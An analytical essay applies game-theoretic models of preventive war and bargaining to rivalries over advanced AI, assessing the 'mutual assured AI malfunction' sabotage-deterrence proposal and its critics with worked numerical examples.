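# Sabotage threats as a limit on AI power shifts: bargaining, credibility and stability

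## What bargaining problem does a fast-rising AI power create?

A sabotage threat is one state's conditional threat to disrupt or destroy a rival's AI programme, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a balance built on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

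The bargaining problem behind the proposal is much older than AI. A state that expects a rival to become far stronger may do better by fighting now than by accepting the terms it will get later, even when both sides know war is wasteful. Below, the "leader" is the state that is ahead in AI and will probably grow stronger because of it. The "laggard" is the state that is behind and expects its bargaining position to worsen.

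Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth. AI might make that growth faster. If AI systems help build better AI systems, one state could reach superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) before its rivals have time to adjust.

### Why war is a puzzle

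War leaves two states with less to divide than they had before. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that can foresee this loss fight instead of agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that the war would produce.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB. A's expected payoff from war is p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Any peaceful division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

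He illustrates it with two players who can either split $100 by agreement or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any whole-dollar split from 31–69 to 69–31.

The costs in this model are relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that cA and cB are large when two states have little to win from each other, even if neither would suffer much damage. Conversely, if the prize from AI is lasting dominance, the same damage is smaller relative to it, so the bargaining range is narrower.

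The result also requires that the states can divide whatever they dispute. Dominance through AI looks hard to divide, since it seems to go to one state or to none. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answered this objection for indivisible prizes in general. The two sides could avoid war by drawing lots at the same odds that a war would give them. The obstacle is that the loser would have no reason to honour the draw.

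### Private information

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range. One is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong state may lose its advantage by proving its strength. Fearon writes that before their 1904 war, Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its forces. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's announcements, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

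AI probably makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger.

Better information does not always prevent war, however. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders moved towards war as they became surer of what Hitler wanted. Some pairs of states would fight even if they knew everything about each other, and Fearon's second mechanism, the commitment problem, explains how.

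### Commitment problems, and the difference between pre-emption and prevention

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. States face the same problem because no higher authority can enforce their agreements.

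The gunslingers' problem is pre-emption, which the survey *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) distinguishes from prevention. A state launches a pre-emptive war to forestall an attack it thinks is imminent, which makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. It launches a preventive war to stop the balance of power from shifting against it, which can make sense without a first-strike advantage. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common and important in practice.

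The laggard in an AI race can have a preventive motive to attack even if the leader never plans to attack it. Writers on AI sometimes mislabel this motive "pre-emptive".

### Fearon's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model of prevention, two states bargain over a disputed good in an endless series of periods. In each period, the rising state, A, demands a share of the good, and B either accepts or fights. A war ends the bargaining permanently, and the winner keeps the whole good. A's chance of winning a war rises from p1 in the first period to p2 in every later one. Both states value a gain next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now.

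The solution works backwards. From the second period on, A will demand p2 + cB(1 − δ), the share that leaves B just willing to give in. B can foresee this in the first period, while it is still relatively strong. The most that A can do to placate B is to hand over everything available in that one period. B attacks regardless if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

Roughly, the decline that B expects is too large relative to its costs of war.

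Both states agree on the odds, so ignorance does not explain this result. B, the declining state, "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, rather than an invasion. His historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russian military power grow. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon argues that this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. A similar fear among AI rivals might likewise make a crisis that began for other reasons more dangerous.

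### Powell's general condition

Fearon's formula depends on the rising state making all the demands. Powell found a condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. Let V be the present value of everything the states will ever divide. Let M1 be what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting, and M2 what the declining state can secure. Bargaining breaks down when

δM1(later) − M1(now) > V − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

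The left side is how much more the rising state can take by force, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the value a deal would save by avoiding war.

A state that can get M1(later) by fighting will never accept less, so it cannot credibly promise to accept less. The most it can credibly offer its rival is therefore everything at stake now, plus whatever remains of the future stakes after subtracting M1(later). If the rival can win more than that by fighting today, it will fight.

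Baliga and Sjöström prove a version of the same result: if the shift is large enough, no procedure for negotiating short-term deals can produce lasting peace. Powell shows that the inequality also covers some disputes over territory that is itself a source of power. It covers pre-emption too, because a state that declines to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so. In each case, the shift is both large and fast. If war destroys a fraction d of the value at stake and the states are patient, Powell's condition for preventive war reduces to a shift greater than d/(1 − d). For a war that destroys a tenth of the value, the shift would have to exceed about 11 percentage points.

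### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real pair of states. The assumptions are these:

- The states divide something worth 1 in the present and 4 in the future, both in today's terms.
- Each state acts as a single decision-maker, cares only about its own expected payoff and is neutral towards risk. Both know all the numbers.
- The leader wins a war now with probability 0.6. It wins a later war with probability 0.6 plus the power shift.
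- A war costs each side 0.2, whenever it happens, and the winner takes all the value that remains.
- The leader can give away the present, but it cannot hand over future value in advance or borrow against it.
- The leader makes the later offers, so it offers the laggard only what the laggard could get from a later war.
- The laggard can stop the shift only by fighting now.

If war starts now, the laggard has a 0.4 chance of winning the full 5, which is worth 2.0, or 1.8 after subtracting the 0.2 it would lose in the fighting. The same calculation gives the leader 2.8. Together they would have 4.6 instead of 5, so a deal could save 0.4.

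Now suppose the power shift is 0.3. The leader would win a future war with probability 0.9, and the laggard could expect 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from fighting, so the leader offers it 0.2. Even if the laggard also receives everything at stake in the present, peace is worth only 1.2 to it, so it attacks.

If power is expected to shift by s, the best peace is worth 2.4 − 4s to the laggard, for shifts up to 0.35. Beyond that, the laggard would not fight later at all and gets nothing then. Fighting now is worth 1.8 to the laggard, which equals the value of the best peace when s is 0.15. This is the war threshold. If the expected shift is larger, the laggard does better by fighting now than by taking any deal on offer.

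| Power shift | War now | Best peace if the leader makes the later offers | Best peace if the laggard gets the whole later surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

*All figures are the laggard's expected payoff.*

The last column applies Powell's condition, under which the laggard bargains so well that the leader keeps only what it could win in a later war. This raises the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25, so the threshold depends on who makes the later offers. A shift of 0.3 exceeds both thresholds and leads to war either way. Fearon's formula gives a threshold of 0.16 with a δ of 0.8, which also makes the future worth four times the present. This differs slightly from 0.15 because Fearon discounts the cost of a later war.

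If the harm war does to each side rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold stays at 0.15. The laggard suffers that harm if it fights now, and if it waits, the leader reduces its later offer by the same amount. Attacking stops making sense at every size of shift only when the harm to the laggard is 1 or more, because the present alone is then worth at least as much as fighting. If the laggard gets the later surplus, the same rise in harm lifts the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40.

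A leader that rises slowly has time to offer the laggard enough to prevent war. Suppose the shift comes later, so that the present is worth 2 and the future 3. War now still gives the laggard 1.8, but the leader can offer it the whole of the present, worth 2, which is better than attacking no matter how far power shifts later.

### Why a promise to share does not help

The leader's obvious remedy is to promise the laggard part of the later gains. If the shift is 0.3, the leader could give the laggard everything in the present and promise it 1.0 of the 4 available in the future. Both would prefer this to war, because the laggard would get 2.0 instead of 1.8 and the leader 3.0 instead of 2.8.

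Later, though, the leader can cut the laggard's share from 1.0 to 0.2 without provoking a fight. It could even start a war and expect 3.4, more than the 3.0 it promised to accept. The laggard can foresee this, so the promise does not stop it from attacking.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. States keep many agreements because breaking a treaty can lose them trade and military partners. Delaney argues that this check may fail if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can stop it from getting what it wants. By definition, other states could not then punish it for breaking its word. On this account, rivals might happily accept a neighbour with superintelligence that was certain to share the resulting wealth, but they cannot accept having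 their sovereignty depend on its goodwill. Delaney puts the chance that a state which alone develops superintelligence would gain such an advantage at more than half, a personal judgement not based on a model.

Definitions of the advantage vary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military superiority to effectively take over the world. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also require that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. In the worked example, the advantage corresponds to a shift of 0.4, at which the leader is certain to win and peace is worth at most 1.0 to the laggard. Whether AI could give a state this advantage over a nuclear-armed rival is disputed. Fearon himself, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive.

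The leader could attach a penalty to breaking its promise, an option that Patell and Guest examine and political scientists call tying one's hands. In the example, the leader gains 0.8 by cutting the laggard's share, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.8 and still hurt after AI had made the leader stronger. A public pledge is unlikely to create a penalty that large. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when their own country profits, and a fine that looks large today may look trivial after rapid economic growth. Governments also change, and a laggard that trusts today's officials may doubt their successors.

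Patell and Guest are less pessimistic when the laggard is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is about to get one, or whether the leader would use it to destroy other states. Partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. If the laggard in the example expects either a shift of 0.3 or no shift at all, it attacks only if the expected shift exceeds 0.15, which means it must think the shift more likely than not. This seems to me the most important qualification to Delaney's argument, because no government today can be certain of any of the three points.

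### Bargaining over the shift itself

If the promise fails because power will shift, the states might bargain over the shift itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. An AI leader could in principle share its models or chips, or slow down. In the example, it would have to reduce the shift from 0.3 to 0.15 or less, and the laggard would have to be able to verify the reduction.

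The theory also assumes that war resolves the commitment problem, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that it does not specify how. The example fills this gap by assuming that the winner takes everything. If an attack only delayed the leader's programme, the laggard would face the same decline a few years later, and 1.8 would overstate what it gains by attacking.

Fearon mentions another way to avoid war. If the laggard could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. In the example, the laggard prefers peace only if it gets the whole present and at least 0.8 of the future, which leaves the leader 3.2. With a shift of 0.2, a later war is worth 3.0 to the leader, so it would accept those terms from a laggard that was bound to fight. With a shift of 0.3, a later war is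 worth 3.4, so the leader would rather fight. A threat of later war would not secure those terms against a shift that large, and the laggard would need a threat that prevents the shift.

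## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and what does it claim?

Mutual assured AI malfunction is a proposal for a threat of that kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can and will disrupt a rival's AI programme before the rival turns a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A leading state that expects this has less reason to seek such dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

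In the bargaining model, the laggard goes to war because it has no other way to stop the power shift. Sabotage might let it do so without going to war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, suggests that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

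### A danger whether or not the rival keeps control

The proposal starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival in two ways. First, a rival that controls the system may become strong enough to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop new weapons much faster than others could, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. Second, if the rival loses control of the system, the AI may endanger every country, including the one that built it.

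The danger of losing control of AI complicates bargaining. Even if the leader could bind itself to share its gains, the laggard would still have to trust the leader's engineers to keep the AI under control. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leader's allies would have reason to worry too. But a leader that took the danger seriously would value its own project less and might need less deterring.

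Hendrycks and Khoja think that both dangers are most likely to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously instead of assisting human researchers as they do now. The threat of sabotage is therefore aimed mainly at this activity, although critics doubt that it is a clear enough red line.

### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly severe responses. It begins with espionage, which a state uses to learn how far its rival has got. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished system performs badly. Overt cyberattacks follow, and then physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The ladder then extends to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

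A state that escalates gradually can show how seriously it takes the rival's project before it does anything irreversible. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the early steps to be useful if the leader refuses to stop. The leader would have to spend money and time on protection, leaving less for research, and others would learn something about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

All this depends on sabotage being relatively easy, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think it is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily move them underground. Most laboratories are poorly secured against a capable government. Rivals could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing any of these weaknesses would slow the leader down.

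These are facts about how companies build AI today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that projects using many thousands of advanced chips are probably visible and vulnerable, but warns that this could change. It also questions whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly. Each attack may lead the victim to fix the weakness it exploited, so the attacker could eventually run out of methods.

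### Measures to keep the balance steady

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the balance to look after itself, and they recommend several measures:

- States should tell each other what the ladder looks like, so that a limited act of sabotage does not pass for the opening of a war.
- They should build data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.
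- They should let rivals see into their data centres. A state that can check what a rival is doing has less reason to attack on a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

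Some of these measures require agreement, but the minimal form of the balance needs no new treaty, because each state relies on its own spies and means of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

### A description and a recommendation

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that MAIM is probably both the most widely discussed diagnosis of the danger of conflict on the way to superintelligence and the most widely discussed prescription for it. The diagnosis is that states already face mutual threats of sabotage, whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. The prescription is that they should maintain this situation and make it safer. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls these "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM", and notes that critics have often confused them.

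The descriptive claim may mean only that states have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, which is plausible if the arguments above are right. It could instead mean that fear of sabotage already restrains the leaders, but Hendrycks and Khoja's own essay provides evidence against this. They report that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which the threat should deter. They also concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

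Their essay is more cautious than the original paper, which describes MAIM as already the default. The essay describes the default as "unstructured preemption", which its recommended measures would convert into a more stable form of deterrence. In this version, states still have to build most of what makes the arrangement safe.

A government can accept the description without accepting the recommendation. It might think sabotage is likely and consider preventing it more important than almost anything else. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but their recommendation requires states to keep attacks possible, because a threat that can't be carried out would not deter anyone.

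Delaney judges the recommendation by comparing three possible futures. Sabotage might lead to a nuclear war between the United States and China, or to a negotiated slowdown that would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Or China might not interfere, leaving the United States to race to superintelligence alone. Which risk is worth taking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without the extra time, and how much worse one finds a future shared with China than one dominated by the United States.

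People who answer these questions differently will want opposite policies. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to a race should want data centres in remote places and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who prefers the race should want hardened data centres and a credible American promise of severe retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats mutual sabotage as a separate scenario and rates the risk of war as high and the risk of lost control as medium. It expresses uncertainty about whether such a regime is likely or would be stable, and favours an internationally coordinated halt.

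### Delaney's three premises

Delaney also estimates how likely the descriptive claim is to prove true. He assumes that the United States leads and that China might attack, although he thinks the same logic would apply to other rivals. He treats each country as a single decision-maker. This simplification fits the United States less well while private companies make many of the key decisions about AI.

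| Premise | Delaney's credence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Talk of decisive advantages may remain too speculative for China's establishment |
| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% | Beginning such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult |
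| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Its leaders may regard giving way as weak, or AI work may continue despite the attacks |

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. The attacks he considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes on infrastructure, with the most severe by far the least likely. He thinks the United States would probably back down because a determined China could do real damage without using nuclear weapons, and because Americans care much more about avoiding a major war than about dominating the world.

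Multiplying the three figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are again his personal judgements.

He describes the premises as "largely independent", but his own text gives reasons to doubt this. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the attack and the American response are connected. Suppose China already fears disempowerment, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked, and China correctly predicts the American response. China launches an effective attack 80% of the time if it expects the United States to back down, and 30% of the time if it does not. The overall chance of an effective attack is still 60%, but the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down is 48%, compared with 36% if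 the two were independent. After multiplying by the 70% chance that China fears disempowerment, the final figure is 34% instead of 25%.

The connection could also work the other way, since an attack that sets the United States back six months might make it angrier and less willing to give in than a minor one would. If Delaney's percentages did not reflect any connections of this kind, they would be compatible with any final figure from 0 to 60%.

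However, his calculation doesn't require the premises to be independent. He words the second premise as conditional on the first, and the third as conditional on both. If each percentage already assumes that the earlier premises hold, multiplying them is correct even if the premises are closely related. The remaining doubt is whether 60% is the right estimate for an American retreat *after* China has carried out a damaging attack.

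Delaney's definition of success causes a more serious problem. His second premise holds only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so if it holds, that delay has happened whether or not the United States later backs down. By his own numbers, the chance of such a delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat.

Neither number covers the case in which the threat works without an attack. Delaney recognises that the United States might decide not to race, or not to race visibly, if it expected China to attack and expected to give way itself. China would then have no need to attack, so the second premise would count as false even though deterrence had succeeded. His estimate helps locate disagreements, but it leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want.

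### Who is the aggressor?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI work is itself "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power.

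*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the proposal's authors published the week the paper was released, asks American readers to imagine China in the lead and consider how the United States might reasonably respond. Readers who would excuse American sabotage in that case have to explain why they would not excuse Chinese sabotage when the United States leads.

The reply does not show that the threat is free of coercion, because any deterrent threat is meant to make another government give up something it wants. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that coercing the leader is justified, and this depends on what the leader is doing. A state might build superintelligence for economic reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises this possibility even for states that have credibly renounced dominance over each other. "Bid for dominance" would then describe the laggard's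 fear better than the leader's purpose. In Fearon's theory, that fear can be enough to cause a war, but this does not mean it is enough to justify one.

The original paper calls the sabotage "preventive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it "preemption", a change that reflects the same dispute. Under the usual distinction, sabotage is preemptive only if it forestalls an imminent attack. To justify the term, they argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. A reader who rejects that argument should still call the sabotage preventive, and will probably find it harder to defend.

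Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that would exist without it. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They are right that the laggard's motive to attack doesn't depend on a doctrine, since it arises in the bargaining model without one. But a doctrine could change how often states act on that motive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt rival projects, which could encourage attacks that governments would now consider unacceptable. A doctrine could also prevent mistaken attacks by making communication clearer. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be larger.

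### The proposal since 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* was last revised on 14 April 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay appears to be the latest restatement by any of the paper's authors. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still cite the original paper and its 2025 critics.

The essay sets a lower standard for success than nuclear deterrence has met. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They argue that MAIM could be useful even if the leading state kept racing, because the threat might steer that state away from the riskiest methods. They doubt that any state would continue at all costs.

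One of the RAND critics has since helped develop an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War, but they propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, whereas MAIM depends on a rival's ability to disrupt it.

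## How could a threat of sabotage hold the expected gain below the point of war?

In the worked example, the laggard attacks if it expects power to shift by more than 0.15, and the leader's AI programme would shift it by 0.3. A threat of sabotage might prevent the war in three ways. It might deter the leader from starting the programme. If the leader does start, limited attacks might slow the programme enough for the laggard to accept the result. Or the leader might pull ahead but remain vulnerable to sabotage, which would give it a reason to keep a promise to share.

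### Deterring the race

In Fearon's model, the power shift is outside the two states' control, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. In their model, one state decides whether to arm. Its rival, which may or may not see this decision, then chooses whether to attack before the investment pays off. If the decision is perfectly visible, peace prevails, because a state does not begin a large build-up that it knows would provoke a preventive war. This result no longer holds if the state can arm in secret.

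Suppose the leader in the example decides openly whether to race. If it races, the laggard attacks, and the leader gets 2.8 from the war. If it holds back, power does not shift and the two can settle. The laggard accepts anything worth at least the 1.8 it could get by fighting, so the leader keeps 3.2 (0.6 from the present and 2.6 from the future), which is 0.4 more than it would get by racing.

A smaller programme would not help the leader either. If the shift is 0.15, the laggard still wants 1.8 in total, and the leader has to give up everything at stake in the present to make up for what the laggard will lose later. The leader again ends up with 3.2, because what it gives up now cancels out what it later gains from the shift in power.

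This result depends on the leader making all the offers. If the laggard makes them, a restrained leader gets a payoff of only 2.8, but it can get 3.2 by racing to a shift of 0.25, the largest the laggard will tolerate under those terms. The threat of war rules out very large shifts, but the leader may still have a reason to race up to the limit.

The example so far has not needed sabotage, because the threat of preventive war is enough to deter a large shift if everyone can see the programme and the leader believes the threat. Sabotage becomes useful if the laggard would not go to war, perhaps because the leader has nuclear weapons. The laggard might still be willing to spoil a training run.

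Debs and Monteiro contrast military investment with economic growth, and AI development involves both. A leader that holds back gives up products and income as well as military strength, and the 3.2 above does not count the lost products and income. If holding back meant giving up more than 0.4 in growth that the leader could still expect after a war, it would race and accept the war.

### Bargaining over power itself

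Restraint could also be part of a deal. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models Fearon's suggestion that a rising state might limit its own strength. Two states divide a territory over two periods. In each period, one state makes an offer, and the other accepts it or starts a war. When the offers cover only territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Fearon's theory.

Chadefaux then lets each offer also cover military resources, whose division determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. Every equilibrium of this game is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. A state that gives up resources today cannot demand as much tomorrow, so its rival does not have to trust it.

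Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, and it agreed to limits that involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects many other cases have left no record, because states that expect a hostile reaction never begin the build-up.

If states can trade power, a war over a power shift needs some obstacle to the trade. Chadefaux discusses several, and they matter for AI:

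- States cannot easily hand over knowledge, experience or morale. He thinks this is less serious than it looks, because such things win wars only in combination with material resources. For AI, the material resources would include chips and data centres.
- Some capabilities come in one piece, such as a first nuclear weapon. The rising state then has to concede too little, and face attack, or so much that it becomes the one with reason to fear its rival. Superintelligence would raise this problem if it arrived in a single jump.
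- Wealth can pay for both consumption and weapons. Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would reduce its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.

The overlap between wealth and power is particularly dangerous if the rising state is less patient than the declining one. The declining state then wants a large immediate concession to protect its future, but the rising state is unwilling to give up that much now. A rising state might be this impatient if its government needed quick economic returns from AI.

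The model also ends after two periods, so a state that gives up resources has no time to rebuild them. An AI leader could agree to stop and then resume work a year later. If the laggard remained able to sabotage the programme, it could respond each time the leader resumed, without going to war or negotiating again.

### Slowing the rise by limited attacks

If the leader races anyway, the laggard can attack the programme instead of going to war with the country. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) studies a state facing a rising power. The state can accept the rise, fight a preventive war, or "hassle", which means using limited force to blunt the power shift so that bargaining can continue. Schram finds that hassling can prevent a larger war and leave both states better off than if they had fought it, although many academics and officials had considered such operations destabilising. His examples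 include Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

Suppose sabotage removes half of the 0.3 shift in the example. The remaining shift is 0.15, and the best peace available to the laggard rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The laggard would also get 1.8 by fighting, so it no longer has a reason to prefer war.

That calculation assumes that sabotage costs the laggard nothing. In practice it may lose agents, use up a cyberweapon that will not work again, or suffer retaliation. If sabotage costs it 0.1, removing half the shift leaves it with 1.7, and it goes to war. To do as well as it would by fighting, it has to remove more:

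| Cost of sabotage to the laggard | Largest shift that can remain | Part of the 0.3 shift that sabotage must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 83% |

If sabotage wastes more than 0.4 in value, even removing the whole shift will not prevent war. The laggard would need a settlement worth more than 2.2 to make the sabotage worthwhile, and the leader would fight rather than concede that much. The limit of 0.4 equals the two states' combined losses from war. The laggard has no reason to choose sabotage unless it wastes less than war does.

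The threat can also affect the leader's first decision. If sabotage costs 0.1 and cuts the shift to 0.125, the leader has to give up everything in the present and can expect 3.1 from the future, minus any damage from the attack. Holding back would have given it 3.2. The advantage of restraint is small here but grows with the damage.

An attack that only delays the programme may be enough. Suppose sabotage lengthens the present, making it worth 1.7 and the future 3.3, but power still eventually shifts by 0.3. The laggard can then get 1.7 in the present and 0.13 later, compared with 1.8 from war. The difference is only about 0.03, so if carrying out the attack reduces the laggard's payoff by more than that, the delay would have to be longer.

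Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that continual low-level attacks might also keep the peace by reducing what the winner of a war would gain. If continuing sabotage halved the value of the future in the example, from 4 to 2, the laggard would get 1.0 from either war or the best peace. The two states would lose 2.0 to sabotage to avoid losing 0.4 to war. The minor operations Liu discusses would destroy much less, so in the example they could prevent war only if the expected shift was barely above the threshold.

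### When better sabotage makes things worse

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a follow-up to the earlier study, shows that getting better at sabotage can leave a laggard worse off, although the argument so far seems to suggest that it should become as good at sabotage as it can.

In this model, the rising state openly chooses how much to invest in future power. Its rival then goes to war, accepts the investment, or sabotages it. The rival can choose any intensity of sabotage, but its own loss from carrying it out rises with the square of the intensity. If the rival doesn't go to war, it proposes a settlement, which the rising state either accepts or fights. The rising state knows what its rival has done in the past, but not everything the rival is able and willing to do now.

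A leader that knew exactly how good the laggard was at sabotage would choose the largest programme that the laggard would answer with sabotage instead of war, leaving the laggard no better off than if it had fought. The worked example gives the same result when the laggard makes the offers. Without sabotage, the leader races to a shift of 0.25. If the laggard can remove 0.15 at a cost of 0.1, and the attack does the leader little other damage, the leader races to 0.375. The laggard gets 1.8 in both cases.

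A laggard can benefit from keeping its ability to sabotage secret. A weak saboteur has no good alternative to war, so a leader that might be facing one may keep its programme small. A laggard that is in fact a strong saboteur benefits from this caution. Schram finds two ways a public improvement in sabotage can remove that benefit, and proves that there are no others within his model.

The improvement may embolden the leader. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, are equally likely to win a war, and would each lose 0.1 by fighting. The leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the laggard is a strong saboteur. Let F measure how easily the laggard can carry out sabotage, at 0.3 for the strong type and 0.2 for the weak type. By Schram's formulas, the leader chooses a programme that would shift power by 0.25, and there is no war. The strong type gets 0.425. The weak type gets 0.4, the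 same as either type would get by fighting.

Now suppose that new equipment, which everyone can see, raises F to 0.5 for the strong type and 0.25 for the weak type. The leader does best to expand its programme to 0.325 and gamble that the laggard is strong. If the laggard is weak, it goes to war, so the chance of war has risen from zero to 20%. Both types now get 0.4, which leaves the strong type worse off even though it has become better at sabotage.

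The improvement may also make the laggard more predictable. When the leader avoids all risk of war, the strong type's advantage over fighting is a quarter of the difference between the two types' values of F. If F rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for the weak type but only from 0.3 to 0.35 for the strong type, this advantage halves, from 0.025 to 0.0125. There is still no war, but the leader has less reason to hold back.

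Schram's main historical example is Iraq. When Iraq refused to admit weapons inspectors in 1998, the United States bombed it for four days. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein may have kept taking risks because he expected further limited strikes rather than the invasion that came in 2003. The model fits this account but does not establish what Saddam expected.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell each other how they would escalate. Schram's model suggests that this could make war less likely but also encourage larger AI programmes, because a leading state has less to fear from racing if it knows its rival will sabotage a training run rather than go to war.

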